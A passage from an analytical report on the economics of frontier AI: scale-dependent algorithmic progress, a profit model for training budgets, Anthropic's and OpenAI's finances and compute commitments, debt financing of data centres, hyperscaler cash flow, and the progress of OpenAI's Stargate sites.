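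This also means that measured progress can be misleading. If a developer trained the same kind of transformer on a larger budget each year without improving the design, its methods would seem to get 63% better every year when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but they would show no improvement over its own model from the year before. A follower that relied on the measured trend to make its next model cheaper could save much less than it expected.

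There are good reasons to treat this result cautiously. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found, using data on real models, that improvements of this kind had a negligible effect. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test improvements in data, and they stopped at 2023, before most of the progress in reinforcement learning.

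Their "2023 scale" is also small by commercial standards, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. A run that size would cost about $30,000 at Grok 4's price per FLOP, and DeepSeek's V3 used about 250 times as much compute. So the finding explains why a university group gains little from new methods, but it is much weaker evidence about a company with $5 million to spend. The same effect would put a developer like DeepSeek at a disadvantage only if the advantage of scale kept growing well beyond 10²⁴ FLOP, and nobody has shown publicly whether it does.

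*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises a different objection. It describes an extreme version of the scale effect:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose the quality of a company's methods is 100, its training compute is 10 and the resulting capability is 100. Suppose also that doubling the quality of the methods leaves capability unchanged, while doubling the compute raises it to 400. A company with better methods would then have to wait for more compute before it could use them.

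But the paper also suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale *because* their budgets were growing. Researchers about to train a model ten times larger have little reason to look for tricks that help only small models. If budgets had stayed flat, they might have found more of these tricks, but the historical record can't show what they would have found.

### The cost of finding better methods

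Scale-dependent methods are hard to recognise cheaply. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such a method can seem only modestly better than the old one in a small experiment, or even worse, and show its value only in a large run. A company that can afford large experiments is therefore more likely to notice it.

Research effort has also risen quickly. Tadepalli estimates that staff at leading developers has grown about 2.4-fold a year, nearly as fast as methods have improved. Each doubling of cumulative research input made AI about 2.1 times as efficient. On those figures, improving methods requires someone to keep paying for a larger research programme. Tadepalli also notes that developers have already used up some of the easiest savings, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

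The transformer, the most valuable method in Gundlach and colleagues' study, was introduced without a large training run. In 2017, Google researchers trained their best translation model with it in three and a half days on eight GPUs, and beat the previous best results at a fraction of the training cost. A cheap experiment can therefore show that an idea is valuable, even if its full value appears only later. However, Google had a large research organisation, and the cost of running eight GPUs doesn't include what it spent on ideas that failed.

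A cheaper method doesn't necessarily lead a company to spend less. If it makes training three times as efficient, a developer with $10 million can do what used to take $30 million, and one with $1 billion can do what used to take $3 billion. Amodei argued in the essay on DeepSeek that better methods typically lead companies to spend more, because more intelligent models are worth so much. Spending since then is consistent with his argument, although a race between companies could also explain it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress". That may be too strong, because most of the gains of 2026 probably came from methods and data, but the companies that made those gains also had the compute to exploit them.

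### Whether a small budget has ever got there first

The clearest case is AlexNet, an image-recognition model that three researchers at the University of Toronto trained in 2012, in under a week, on two graphics cards made for video games. It won that year's main image-recognition competition by a wide margin. But no company was then spending large sums on that kind of model, so AlexNet didn't have to beat a well-funded rival using the same approach.

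Among language models, the closest example of a major gain on a small budget is a team's adaptation of GPT-4 that set a record on the HumanEval programming test, but OpenAI had already paid to develop GPT-4. Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 with fairly small final training runs, but its research budget was in the billions.

There seems to be no clear case since GPT-3 of a developer with a small total budget releasing the most capable general-purpose model of its day. This doesn't prove that it can't happen. The best researchers tend to join companies with a lot of compute, which means few equally talented teams have tried it on a small budget.

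Whether a large budget is *necessary* therefore depends on which of the four senses a developer means. If "necessary" means that nobody could ever reach a capability for less, the evidence is strongly against that claim for any capability that already exists. The cost of a capability that nobody has reached yet will probably fall in the same way, but this is not certain.

If there is a deadline, the price depends mostly on how far behind the frontier the capability will be by then. A company that can wait two years for today's best capability can probably get it for a tenth of today's price or less, though the estimates above are very uncertain. It can't count on such a discount if it wants next year's best capability next year, because the methods that would lower the price may not exist yet.

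So far, a company has needed a budget of the same order of magnitude as the richest developers' to achieve a major gain before them, though not always as large a training run. DeepSeek showed that a good team can stay within a year of the richest developers while spending much less money, which is close enough for many customers.

Cheaper methods help most directly with serving many users, because they lower the price of every answer. But leading companies' compute bills have kept growing three- to fourfold a year while the price of a given score fell 13-fold. A company could cut its bill sharply by offering last year's capability to the same number of people, but its customers could get that capability from an open-weight model.

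## Whether the spending earns its cost and can keep growing

Even if a developer needs tens of billions of dollars to make a major gain before its rivals, the gain may not be worth that much to it, because rivals can match a new model within months and force prices down. A company can also multiply its revenue without any gain in capability by selling its existing model to more people. Revenue is therefore a poor measure of how much capability the money bought, but it largely determines how long developers can keep raising their spending.

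### How much a profit-seeking company should spend

In May 2026 Hao and Merrill worked out what training budget would bring a developer the most profit. They imagine a company without competitors that sells the output of one AI model by the token. Their theory has four parts:

1. A better model meets more customers' minimum quality, so the company can charge more for it. The top price for a token is ω × f(q), where q is quality and ω is a constant.
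2. Quality depends on the number of parameters n and the number of training tokens d: q = min(a × nᵅ, b × dᵝ). Only the smaller term counts, so it pays to enlarge the model and its training text together. The constants a and b rise as methods improve, and α and β are both about 0.3.
3. Training costs 6nd ÷ E dollars, where E is the number of FLOP that a dollar buys. Producing t tokens for customers costs another 2nt ÷ E, so a larger model is also more expensive to run.
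4. To sell more tokens, the company has to lower its price, by δ for each extra token.

If the company sells the most profitable number of tokens, its profit is

(ωf(q) − 2n/E)² ÷ 4δ − 6nd/E

The first term is what it earns from customers after paying to serve them, and the second is the cost of training. Suppose the top price is $10 per million tokens, serving costs $2 per million, and each additional trillion tokens sold lowers the price by $1. The company earns the most, $16 million after serving costs, by selling 4 trillion tokens at $6 per million. Now suppose a better model would raise the top price to $15 and the serving cost to $3. The company would then sell 6 trillion tokens at $9 per million and earn $36 million, so the better model is worth training if it adds less than $20 million to the training cost.

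The answer depends mostly on how demand responds to quality. Hao and Merrill model this with the function f(q) = (1 − q^(−γ)) ÷ γ, where q is quality, or the natural logarithm of q when γ is 0. The top price rises in a straight line with quality if γ is −1, and by the same amount with each doubling of quality if γ is 0. They consider 0 a reasonable but very uncertain default.

They then compared the theory with three trends from Epoch AI: each year, training compute grows fivefold, FLOP per dollar 1.37-fold, and the efficiency of methods threefold. They found that training compute growing this fast would maximize profit only if γ were about −0.77, meaning that demand barely flattens as quality rises. If γ is 0, their default, developers are increasing their training runs faster than would maximize profit.

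The comparison mistakenly sets fivefold growth in FLOP against a limit that Hao and Merrill derive for growth in dollars. Because a dollar buys 37% more FLOP each year, fivefold growth in FLOP needs only about 3.65-fold growth in spending. That is below their limit of 4.11-fold for a γ of 0, so the limit doesn't rule out their default.

But this upper limit is far above the optimum. The table gives the growth in training spending that maximises profit under the formula, assuming the same trends. It leaves out the cost of serving customers, which shrinks over time relative to the top price.

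| γ | Effect on the top price of doubling a high quality | Most profitable growth in training spending |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | doubles it | 5.5-fold a year |
| −0.82 | raises it by 77% | 3.65-fold a year |
| −0.5 | raises it by 41% | 2-fold a year |
| 0 | adds a fixed amount | very slow |

The finding holds despite the error, with a γ of about −0.8. The condition is hard to meet because doubling quality with unchanged methods takes about 100 times the training compute.

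However, developers may not be growing their runs that fast. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of frontier runs grew 2.4-fold a year, which would be optimal if γ were about −0.6. The largest known run less than doubled in the fourteen months between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra.

The theory supports large budgets less strongly if one of the other trends stops. If hardware stops improving, fivefold growth in compute requires fivefold growth in spending, which is too fast even at a γ of −1. If developers run out of training text, a bigger model is no longer worth building, and the best training budget falls by about 27% a year as hardware gets cheaper.

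### What the theory leaves out

Competition can justify a larger budget than the theory recommends, because a company that puts off a training run for a year may lose its customers to rivals, while a company without rivals would lose little. Anthropic evidently sees its position this way. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock-market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) says that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI.

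Competition also lowers the return on a better model. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue to price cuts and discounts between the second and third quarters of 2026. Each company may therefore be right to spend more, given what the others spend, even though they would all earn more if they all spent less.

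Hao and Merrill also treat training data as free and count only the cost of the final training run. The three companies that Denain and Wu studied spent 4 to 10 times as much on total research computing as on the final runs. If the other research costs grow in proportion to the cost of the run, the most profitable growth rate stays the same, but the profit is much smaller and could easily disappear. Better methods are also free in the theory, but in practice developers pay for them through their research budgets.

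The largest uncertainty is whether demand flattens. In a 2025 blog post that Hao and Merrill quote, Sam Altman of OpenAI argued that the value of AI rises so steeply with its intelligence that exponentially growing investment need not stop soon. Hao and Merrill consider the claim poorly defined, and Altman had an interest in making it. But if a slightly better model could take over whole jobs that its predecessor could not, demand might rise faster than quality for a time. The theory also does not account for the possibility that better models speed up research on hardware and methods.

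### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from 144% to 47%. Nolan reports that the company made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Anthropic mainly blames expensive computing bought at short notice, but the loss also includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

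Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a much larger net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, of which $94 billion was an accounting adjustment. Investors had lent Anthropic money through notes that convert into shares. As the shares rose in value, Anthropic had to record the increase in what it owed the noteholders as a loss, although it paid out no cash.

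The cash figures are better evidence of whether the business can support itself. Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion in cash in those nine months, after using $2 billion a year earlier, according to Sacra. Mowshowitz notes that the company had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion. It had therefore used about $10 billion of their money, less than a third of what customers paid it in those nine months.

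OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to leaked accounts summarised in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, November 2026). Anthropic made a profit of about $2.5 billion that quarter on its own adjusted measure, which leaves out share-based pay and the donation charge. The revenue gap between the two companies is partly due to accounting, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full and OpenAI doesn't.

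Two companies with models of similar capability thus had very different financial results, which alone makes it hard to say whether AI spending in general pays off. Anthropic's record shows that its past research spending has paid off on average, but not that the latest billion dollars did or that the next hundred billion will.

### Commitments, and how much of the money serves users

Anthropic's $895 billion in spending commitments do not include another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Together they exceed $1 trillion.

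Over two decades, $895 billion averages $45 billion a year. Anthropic's compute spending had already reached a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter, so the total is less extraordinary than it looks. The amount due over the next twelve months matters more. The Associated Press puts it at $70 billion, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. The company can cover one bad year from its reserves, but probably not several in a row.

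The main risk is the mismatch Kahn (2026) describes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*: Anthropic has to pay its suppliers for years, while its customers can leave at any time.

Little of this money can count as the price of any particular capability gain. In 2025 about 40% of Anthropic's compute spending went to serving customers, and the rest went to research and training for all its models. No comparable split is public for 2026, but serving costs must have fallen relative to revenue. In 2025 Anthropic spent about 60 cents on inference for each dollar of revenue. At that rate, it would have spent $10.2 billion on serving customers in the third quarter of 2026, more than its whole compute bill.

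Spending on inference also differs from spending on research because it largely pays for itself. A company that runs more chips to serve more customers gets revenue from them almost at once. If those customers left, it could in principle stop renting the extra chips, unless it had signed for them years ahead. So a commitment of $895 billion is mostly a bet on how many people will use AI, and only partly on the next model needing a larger training run.

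### The cost of buying too little

In December 2025 and again in February, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that some unnamed companies were taking too much risk with their spending. But by spring, Axios reported, Anthropic's servers could not keep up with demand, and paying customers faced outages and usage limits. When Anthropic lowered its limits at peak hours, OpenAI announced that it would double its own.

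Demand had grown faster than Anthropic had planned for. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in early April. OpenAI took advantage of this by sending its investors a memo arguing that compute had become a limit on what a company could sell, as taekim describes in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. According to the memo, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 and Anthropic had 1.4, and the gap would widen.

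Amodei had said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much. Suppose every $2 of computing supports $3 of sales, and a company has to order a year ahead. If it buys $40 billion of computing and customers want only $30 billion of its product, it loses $10 billion, when a $20 billion order would have made it $10 billion. If it buys $20 billion of computing and customers want $60 billion of its product, it makes $10 billion, when a $40 billion order would have made it $20 billion. Compared with the right order, buying too much costs the company $20 billion and buying too little costs it $10 billion, and only buying too much can bankrupt it. With high enough profit margins, buying too little becomes the more expensive mistake, because the company loses more profit on each missed sale.

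Because it had been cautious, Anthropic had to rent computing in a hurry. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, perhaps at a large premium, for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. That is more than Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2025. The expensive short-term contracts then helped push the company into its third-quarter operating loss.

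taekim concluded in April that OpenAI's bigger bet had been right. The autumn results make that look premature. Anthropic's revenue still grew more than threefold between the first and third quarters, and its operating loss was a small fraction of OpenAI's. Nobody can tell how much more it would have sold with enough servers, though, so the shortage may have cost it billions.

A chip shortage can also slow research, because chips that are serving customers can't be used for experiments. Anthropic scheduled training around the busiest hours, according to a source cited by Axios. A developer that underestimates demand may therefore fall behind in capability even if it has enough money for the next model.

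### Borrowing against future revenue

The largest projects cost more than developers earn, so outsiders have to finance them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt financing for one of them, Anthropic's $50 billion plan for American infrastructure. When Anthropic announced the plan in November 2025, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion.

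About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. The arrangement works in four steps:

1. Investors led by funds of the asset manager Apollo lend to a company set up for this one deal.
2. That company buys the racks of chips as they arrive and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the loans.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the systems, can take over the lease or have the racks sold. It then covers most of what the investors are still owed, up to about $29 billion.

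Broadcom's promise doesn't cover all the debt, which makes it possible to see roughly what the promise is worth.

| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no |

Lenders in group B accept more risk in return for another 2.75 percentage points of interest, which would come to $660 million a year on the $24 billion of group A2. Epoch AI treats this difference as the most Broadcom's support could be worth, because the supported lenders also get their money back first.

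The other $15.2 billion pays for buildings at five sites. The start-up Fluidstack rents the buildings and supplies the space to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner, lenders still asked for 7.75% interest. Epoch AI's analyst thinks the lenders were worried about construction delays and the limits of Google's promise.

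The study concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing for frontier AI. Anthropic didn't need $50 billion in cash, and investors lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom providing any protection. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone want to use the same financing structure for more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2028. At the price of the first deal, the chips alone would cost up to $700 billion.

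One successful deal for a fast-growing company is limited evidence about a market at least fourteen times that size. The guarantees are also weakest when lenders would need them most, because a collapse in AI demand might stop Anthropic from paying just as second-hand chips lost their value and Broadcom's own sales fell. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", so trouble in one place could spread more easily, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

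### When the cloud companies run out of cash

Until recently the big cloud companies could pay for data centres out of their own earnings. Epoch AI found that spending on property and equipment at five of them (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) had grown about 70% a year since 2023, while the cash from their operations had grown about 23% a year. If those trends continued, the spending would exceed the cash around the third quarter of 2026.

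That is roughly what happened. *Free cash flow* is the cash from operations minus capital expenditure. 王馨霖 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, gives the third-quarter figures for four of the companies:

| Company | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion |
| Together | −$26.1 billion |

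Alphabet's figure includes a $5.2 billion European fine and the cost of building up a stock of its own chips. Microsoft's figure was higher because outside suppliers delivered some capacity late. The four companies spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the quarter, 84% more than a year before, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

A company can have negative free cash flow and still make a profit, because it pays for a data centre at once but spreads the cost over several years in its accounts. All five companies remained profitable in Epoch AI's analysis. Their cloud revenue is also growing quickly. In the third quarter it rose 39% at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft and 103% at Google.

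To keep spending at this pace, however, the hyperscalers will need outside funding or savings. If both of Epoch AI's trends continued after the crossover, these sources would have to cover 28% of capital expenditure after one year and 48% after two. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet has already raised $85 billion by selling shares.

Investors have become less patient. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% after the October results, their largest one-day fall as a listed company's stock. Meta's fell 7%, although its revenue beat expectations (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). Meta still had more than $82 billion in cash and securities, so it was in no danger of running out.

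Oracle has less room. In July the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to the lowest investment grade, citing its capital spending, negative cash flow and dependence on a few customers, according to FactSet (2026). S&P expects the free cash flow of six large builders, including these five, to be negative in both 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. If the recovery comes later than that, the companies with the weakest credit will probably have to cut spending first.

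### Why fourfold growth has to end

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI expected a similar increase in 2026. The world's total stock of AI chips grew more slowly, roughly tripling in 2025. For now, developers can grow faster than the total stock by taking a larger share of it, because OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

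The two companies' share of the world's compute can't grow for long. If they start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, their share grows by a third a year, reaching 40% after about two and a half years and 80% within five. After that, their compute can hardly grow faster than chip production.

To keep up fourfold growth after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital expenditure every year, even allowing for better chips. Epoch AI puts that spending at perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, almost 1% of world output. Even if spending only doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI first speeds up the economy dramatically.

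Money is also only one of the limits, since builders need grid connections and local consent.

Developers would still have more compute every year after fourfold growth ended. Suppose the industry's spending stays flat after a year in which the stock of chips tripled, and a dollar buys 30% more computing each year. If nobody retires old chips, the stock grows 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third. Developers could also keep improving their methods on the machines they have.

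### What slower growth would cost in capability

On current trends, the 50% time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so a major gain (a tenfold rise) takes about twelve months. If compute grew more slowly, a major gain would take longer, and how much longer would depend on whether methods kept improving at the same rate.

The next table is a rough illustration. It assumes that the time horizon rises as a power of effective compute, and that present progress comes from compute growing fourfold and methods improving threefold each year. In the middle column, methods keep improving threefold a year however fast compute grows. In the last column, when compute doubles less often, efficiency doubles proportionally less often too.

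| Growth in compute | Time per major gain, methods unaffected | Time per major gain, methods slow too |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold a year | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2-fold a year | 17 months | 24 months |
| 1.3-fold a year | 22 months | 63 months |

The truth is probably between the two columns. Researchers need compute for experiments, so a shortage would slow their work on methods, but they could also look for savings that seemed unnecessary while compute was plentiful. If halving the yearly growth in compute delays a major gain by five months, many customers would hardly mind, but if the delay is a year, a company that slows down alone would lose its lead.

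The past may also be a poor guide to how methods will improve. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or stop for lack of data or energy, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically because AI speeds up its own development. In the last case, a developer might make major gains with less growth in compute than past trends would suggest.

A training delay at Anthropic offers a small test of the question. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, while smaller-scale research continued. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), and their median estimate was that it would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by only two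 to three days.

That is about an hour and a half for each day the run is delayed. One likely reason is that delaying a run frees its chips for experiments, which improve the eventual model, while other developers carry on as before. A lasting cut in Anthropic's compute would take away those experiments too, so the estimate is a poor guide to the effect of a smaller budget.

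## Announced data centres compared with what was built

Developers' plans for more computing depend largely on unfinished data centres. The best-known plan is Stargate, a $500 billion programme of American data centres for OpenAI, which the company and its partners announced in January 2025. By November 2026, one of the seven sites was running, at an estimated cost of $31 billion. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the $500 billion stood for and how long such projects normally take.

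### From a headline to a working model

A data centre goes through roughly seven stages before it produces a new model:

1. In an *announcement*, a company states a plan. Nobody owes anybody anything yet.
2. A *letter of intent* sets out terms that two parties hope to agree on. Most of it usually doesn't bind them.
3. A *binding contract* obliges one party to supply capacity and the other to pay for it, often over many years.
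4. In *financing*, lenders and investors commit the money to build.
5. *Construction* runs from clearing the land to handing the building over to its tenant.
6. The site has *powered capacity* once its chips have electricity and work.
7. In a *training run*, the developer uses some of those chips to make a model. The others run experiments or serve customers.

Builders often take the stages out of order. At a Stargate campus in Shackelford County, Texas, the developer Vantage started clearing land in August 2025. The state approved a gas plant big enough to power the whole campus only in November 2026, according to *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026). An earlier permit had covered less than half of the power the campus needs.

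Projects fail most often in their early stages, because announcing one costs almost nothing. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) take a project seriously once it has at least two of land, a source of power and permits, and preferably all three.

### Why the sums don't compare

Vantage puts the cost of the 1.4-gigawatt Shackelford site at $25 billion, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture*, while Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* estimates $53 billion. Epoch AI's estimate includes the chips, which Oracle will own. Vantage's figure almost certainly doesn't, since Vantage only supplies the buildings.

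Dividing each sum by the capacity it is supposed to pay for shows how much the contents vary.

| Sum | What it is | Per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion for 10 gigawatts | Stargate as announced | $50 billion |
| Over $300 billion for 4.5 gigawatts | agreement between Oracle and OpenAI | over $67 billion |
| $25 billion for 1.4 gigawatts | Vantage's price for Shackelford | $18 billion |
| $53 billion for 1.4 gigawatts | Epoch AI's estimate for Shackelford | $38 billion |
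| Up to $250 billion for 10 gigawatts | loan guarantee that Nvidia first proposed in Ohio | up to $25 billion |

The Oracle agreement is worth nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate of the construction cost, perhaps because it also covers running the sites. The Nvidia figure is a guarantee rather than a cost, since a guarantor pays only if another party can't.

Data centre capacities given in gigawatts aren't always comparable, because companies quote either *IT power* or *facility power* and don't always say which. IT power is what reaches the computing equipment. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and other overheads, which typically add 20% to 50%, according to Epoch AI. The first Stargate site, at Abilene in Texas, has 824 megawatts of IT power and about 1.2 gigawatts of facility power.

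One campus can also appear in several companies' totals. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, reports that two firms are developing a site in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, that Oracle will lease for 18 years, with OpenAI as the final customer. The developers can report a construction project, Oracle can report a lease and a chip purchase, and OpenAI can report a spending commitment, although much of the money is the same.

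### Stargate's first year

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) introduced a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion" over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. Its shareholders were OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investment company SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. Data Center Dynamics reported that SoftBank would be responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations. According to Just Security, President Trump promised at the White House that the project would create over 100,000 American jobs "almost immediately".

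Crusoe, a data-centre developer, began clearing land at Abilene, Stargate's one working site, about eight months before the Stargate announcement. The site is therefore poor evidence that the announcement led to any construction.

In February 2026 the new company still had no staff and had not developed any data centres for OpenAI, according to Wallstreetcn's *A year after the White House press conference* (2026), a secondhand account based on unnamed insiders. Within weeks of the announcement, the partners were disagreeing about who should lead and how to divide the work.

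OpenAI also considered building data centres by itself. Its staff travelled the country to find sites that could have power by 2026 or 2027, but lenders were unwilling to put billions into an unproven plan by a company that was burning billions a year. OpenAI found that the same capacity would cost it much less if Oracle, which had better credit, signed the lease and supplied the computing to OpenAI. So how much money a developer needs depends partly on how much lenders trust it.

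OpenAI and Oracle agreed in July 2025 that Oracle would develop 4.5 gigawatts of data centre capacity at several sites, and that the two companies would share any cost overruns and savings. At another site, in Milam County, Texas, OpenAI and SoftBank each wanted to be the owner. After several trips to Japan, OpenAI's negotiators settled for a long lease and control over the design, while SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy would build and own the campus.

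In September 2025 the partners named five new sites, which brought their plans to nearly 7 gigawatts and more than $400 billion over three years (Fortune, 2025). Construction Dive reported that they said they were ahead of schedule to reach $500 billion and 10 gigawatts by the end of that year. They must have meant planned capacity, because Abilene had about 0.1 gigawatts of IT power running at the time. Wallstreetcn reports that OpenAI missed even the looser target of securing 10 gigawatts of commitments through SoftBank and Oracle in 2025.

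OpenAI was also buying computing capacity elsewhere. It signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud division in November 2025, according to Converge Digest. It signed another contract with Google's cloud division. By its own count, OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and Abilene could have supplied only a small part of that.

In March 2026 OpenAI dropped a plan to enlarge Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts and said it would put the capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then took the neighbouring 900 megawatts, so the cancellation changed Stargate but the country didn't lose a data centre.

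### Where the sites stand

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted seven American sites in April 2026, with more than 9 gigawatts of planned facility power. Only 0.3 gigawatts was operating, all of it at Abilene. Epoch AI first published twice that figure because four of the eight buildings there looked finished in satellite images. It corrected the count when a post by Oracle implied that only two were in use.

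Abilene then grew quickly. On 10 September Oracle told investors that it had delivered six buildings with 618 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two buildings started operating around 1 November. This is an extrapolation from the pace of the earlier buildings, and Oracle had given no date. If the estimate is right, the site's capacity rose fourfold in about six months.

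The next table adds the latest observations to the April count. These observations come from the sources already named, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, and its entries for *OpenAI Stargate Milam*, *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* and *OpenAI Stargate Michigan*.

| Site | Planned facility power | Latest known state | Epoch AI's completion date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 gigawatts | all eight buildings probably running (November) | reached |
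| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | construction well under way (October) | November 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | structural work on the main buildings (June) | end of 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | first building framed, roofing under way (March) | end of 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | two buildings half roofed (July) | end of 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | groundwork (March) | end of 2028 |
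| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 | some land cleared (April) | unknown |

About 13% of the planned power was running 45% of the way through the four years. This comparison makes construction look further behind than it is, because a site delivers no power for its first year or more and then a large amount at once.

Epoch AI's cost estimates for the six larger sites add up to about $255 billion, about half of the $500 billion announced. A 10-gigawatt campus in Ohio, which OpenAI leased in August 2026, would cost about another $300 billion at the same price per gigawatt of IT power. The $500 billion is a plausible price for everything OpenAI now hopes to use, but much of that would come after January 2029, when the four years end.

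### Stalled, or changed

One reading of this record is that Stargate stalled. The company that was supposed to invest the money never started operating, lenders turned OpenAI down, and the partners missed their own target for commitments. There is also little evidence that they spent the $100 billion they promised to deploy immediately. Abilene had cost about $31 billion by November 2026. Chips account for most of a data centre's cost, and none were running at the other sites.

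On the other reading, the project changed form while construction continued. Oracle and SoftBank's subsidiary took over the work planned for the joint venture. Builders broke ground at five more large sites between August 2025 and January 2026, within a year of the announcement. If Epoch AI's dates are right, they will finish more than 9 gigawatts of capacity almost exactly when the four years end.

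The satellite images support the second reading about the buildings, but the first is closer to the truth about the money. Nobody had $500 billion in January 2025, and the partners spent the following year working out who could borrow it. The new arrangement also moved much of the risk to Oracle, whose credit rating had fallen to the lowest investment grade by July 2026.

OpenAI needed only a small part of the $500 billion Stargate plan to train its largest known model. It pretrained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Each building there holds about 50,000 GPUs, so two buildings and perhaps part of a third would have been enough. Two buildings cost about $7.8 billion, or 1.6% of the planned total. At 25% utilisation, they could perform Astra's estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a little under six months.

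If the next model is about Astra's size, most of the $500 billion, like most of Anthropic's commitments, would therefore pay for something else. Stargate is also not evidence that a much larger run would have produced a bigger gain, because Abilene reached its full size only after Astra's release.

### Nvidia's smaller guarantee

The Ohio campus belongs to SB Energy, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, August 2026). Nvidia, which would sell many of the chips, proposed to guarantee up to $250 billion of the financing. Within weeks it had reduced its initial commitment to less than $120 billion, according to *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

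The revised guarantee covers only the first 5 gigawatts, at just under $24 billion per gigawatt compared with up to $25 billion before, so Nvidia has hardly changed its support per gigawatt. It has put off deciding about the other 5 gigawatts. Alan Howard, an analyst at Omdia, thinks the original promise had made Nvidia's investors very nervous about the company's finances.

The decision is still some reason to doubt that the later gigawatts will be built. Nvidia would profit more than almost anyone if OpenAI filled the whole campus with chips, yet it wasn't willing to promise lenders that OpenAI would be able to pay for them. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had reportedly told colleagues that the company might be unable to honour future computing contracts if revenue grew too slowly (Quartz, 2026). Broadcom and Google back Anthropic's debt-financed sites in a similar way, but for far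 smaller sums.

In August, Nvidia also announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock and other financial firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. The total is the same as Stargate's, but it is a target for what investors might put into many companies' projects.

### How many projects are late

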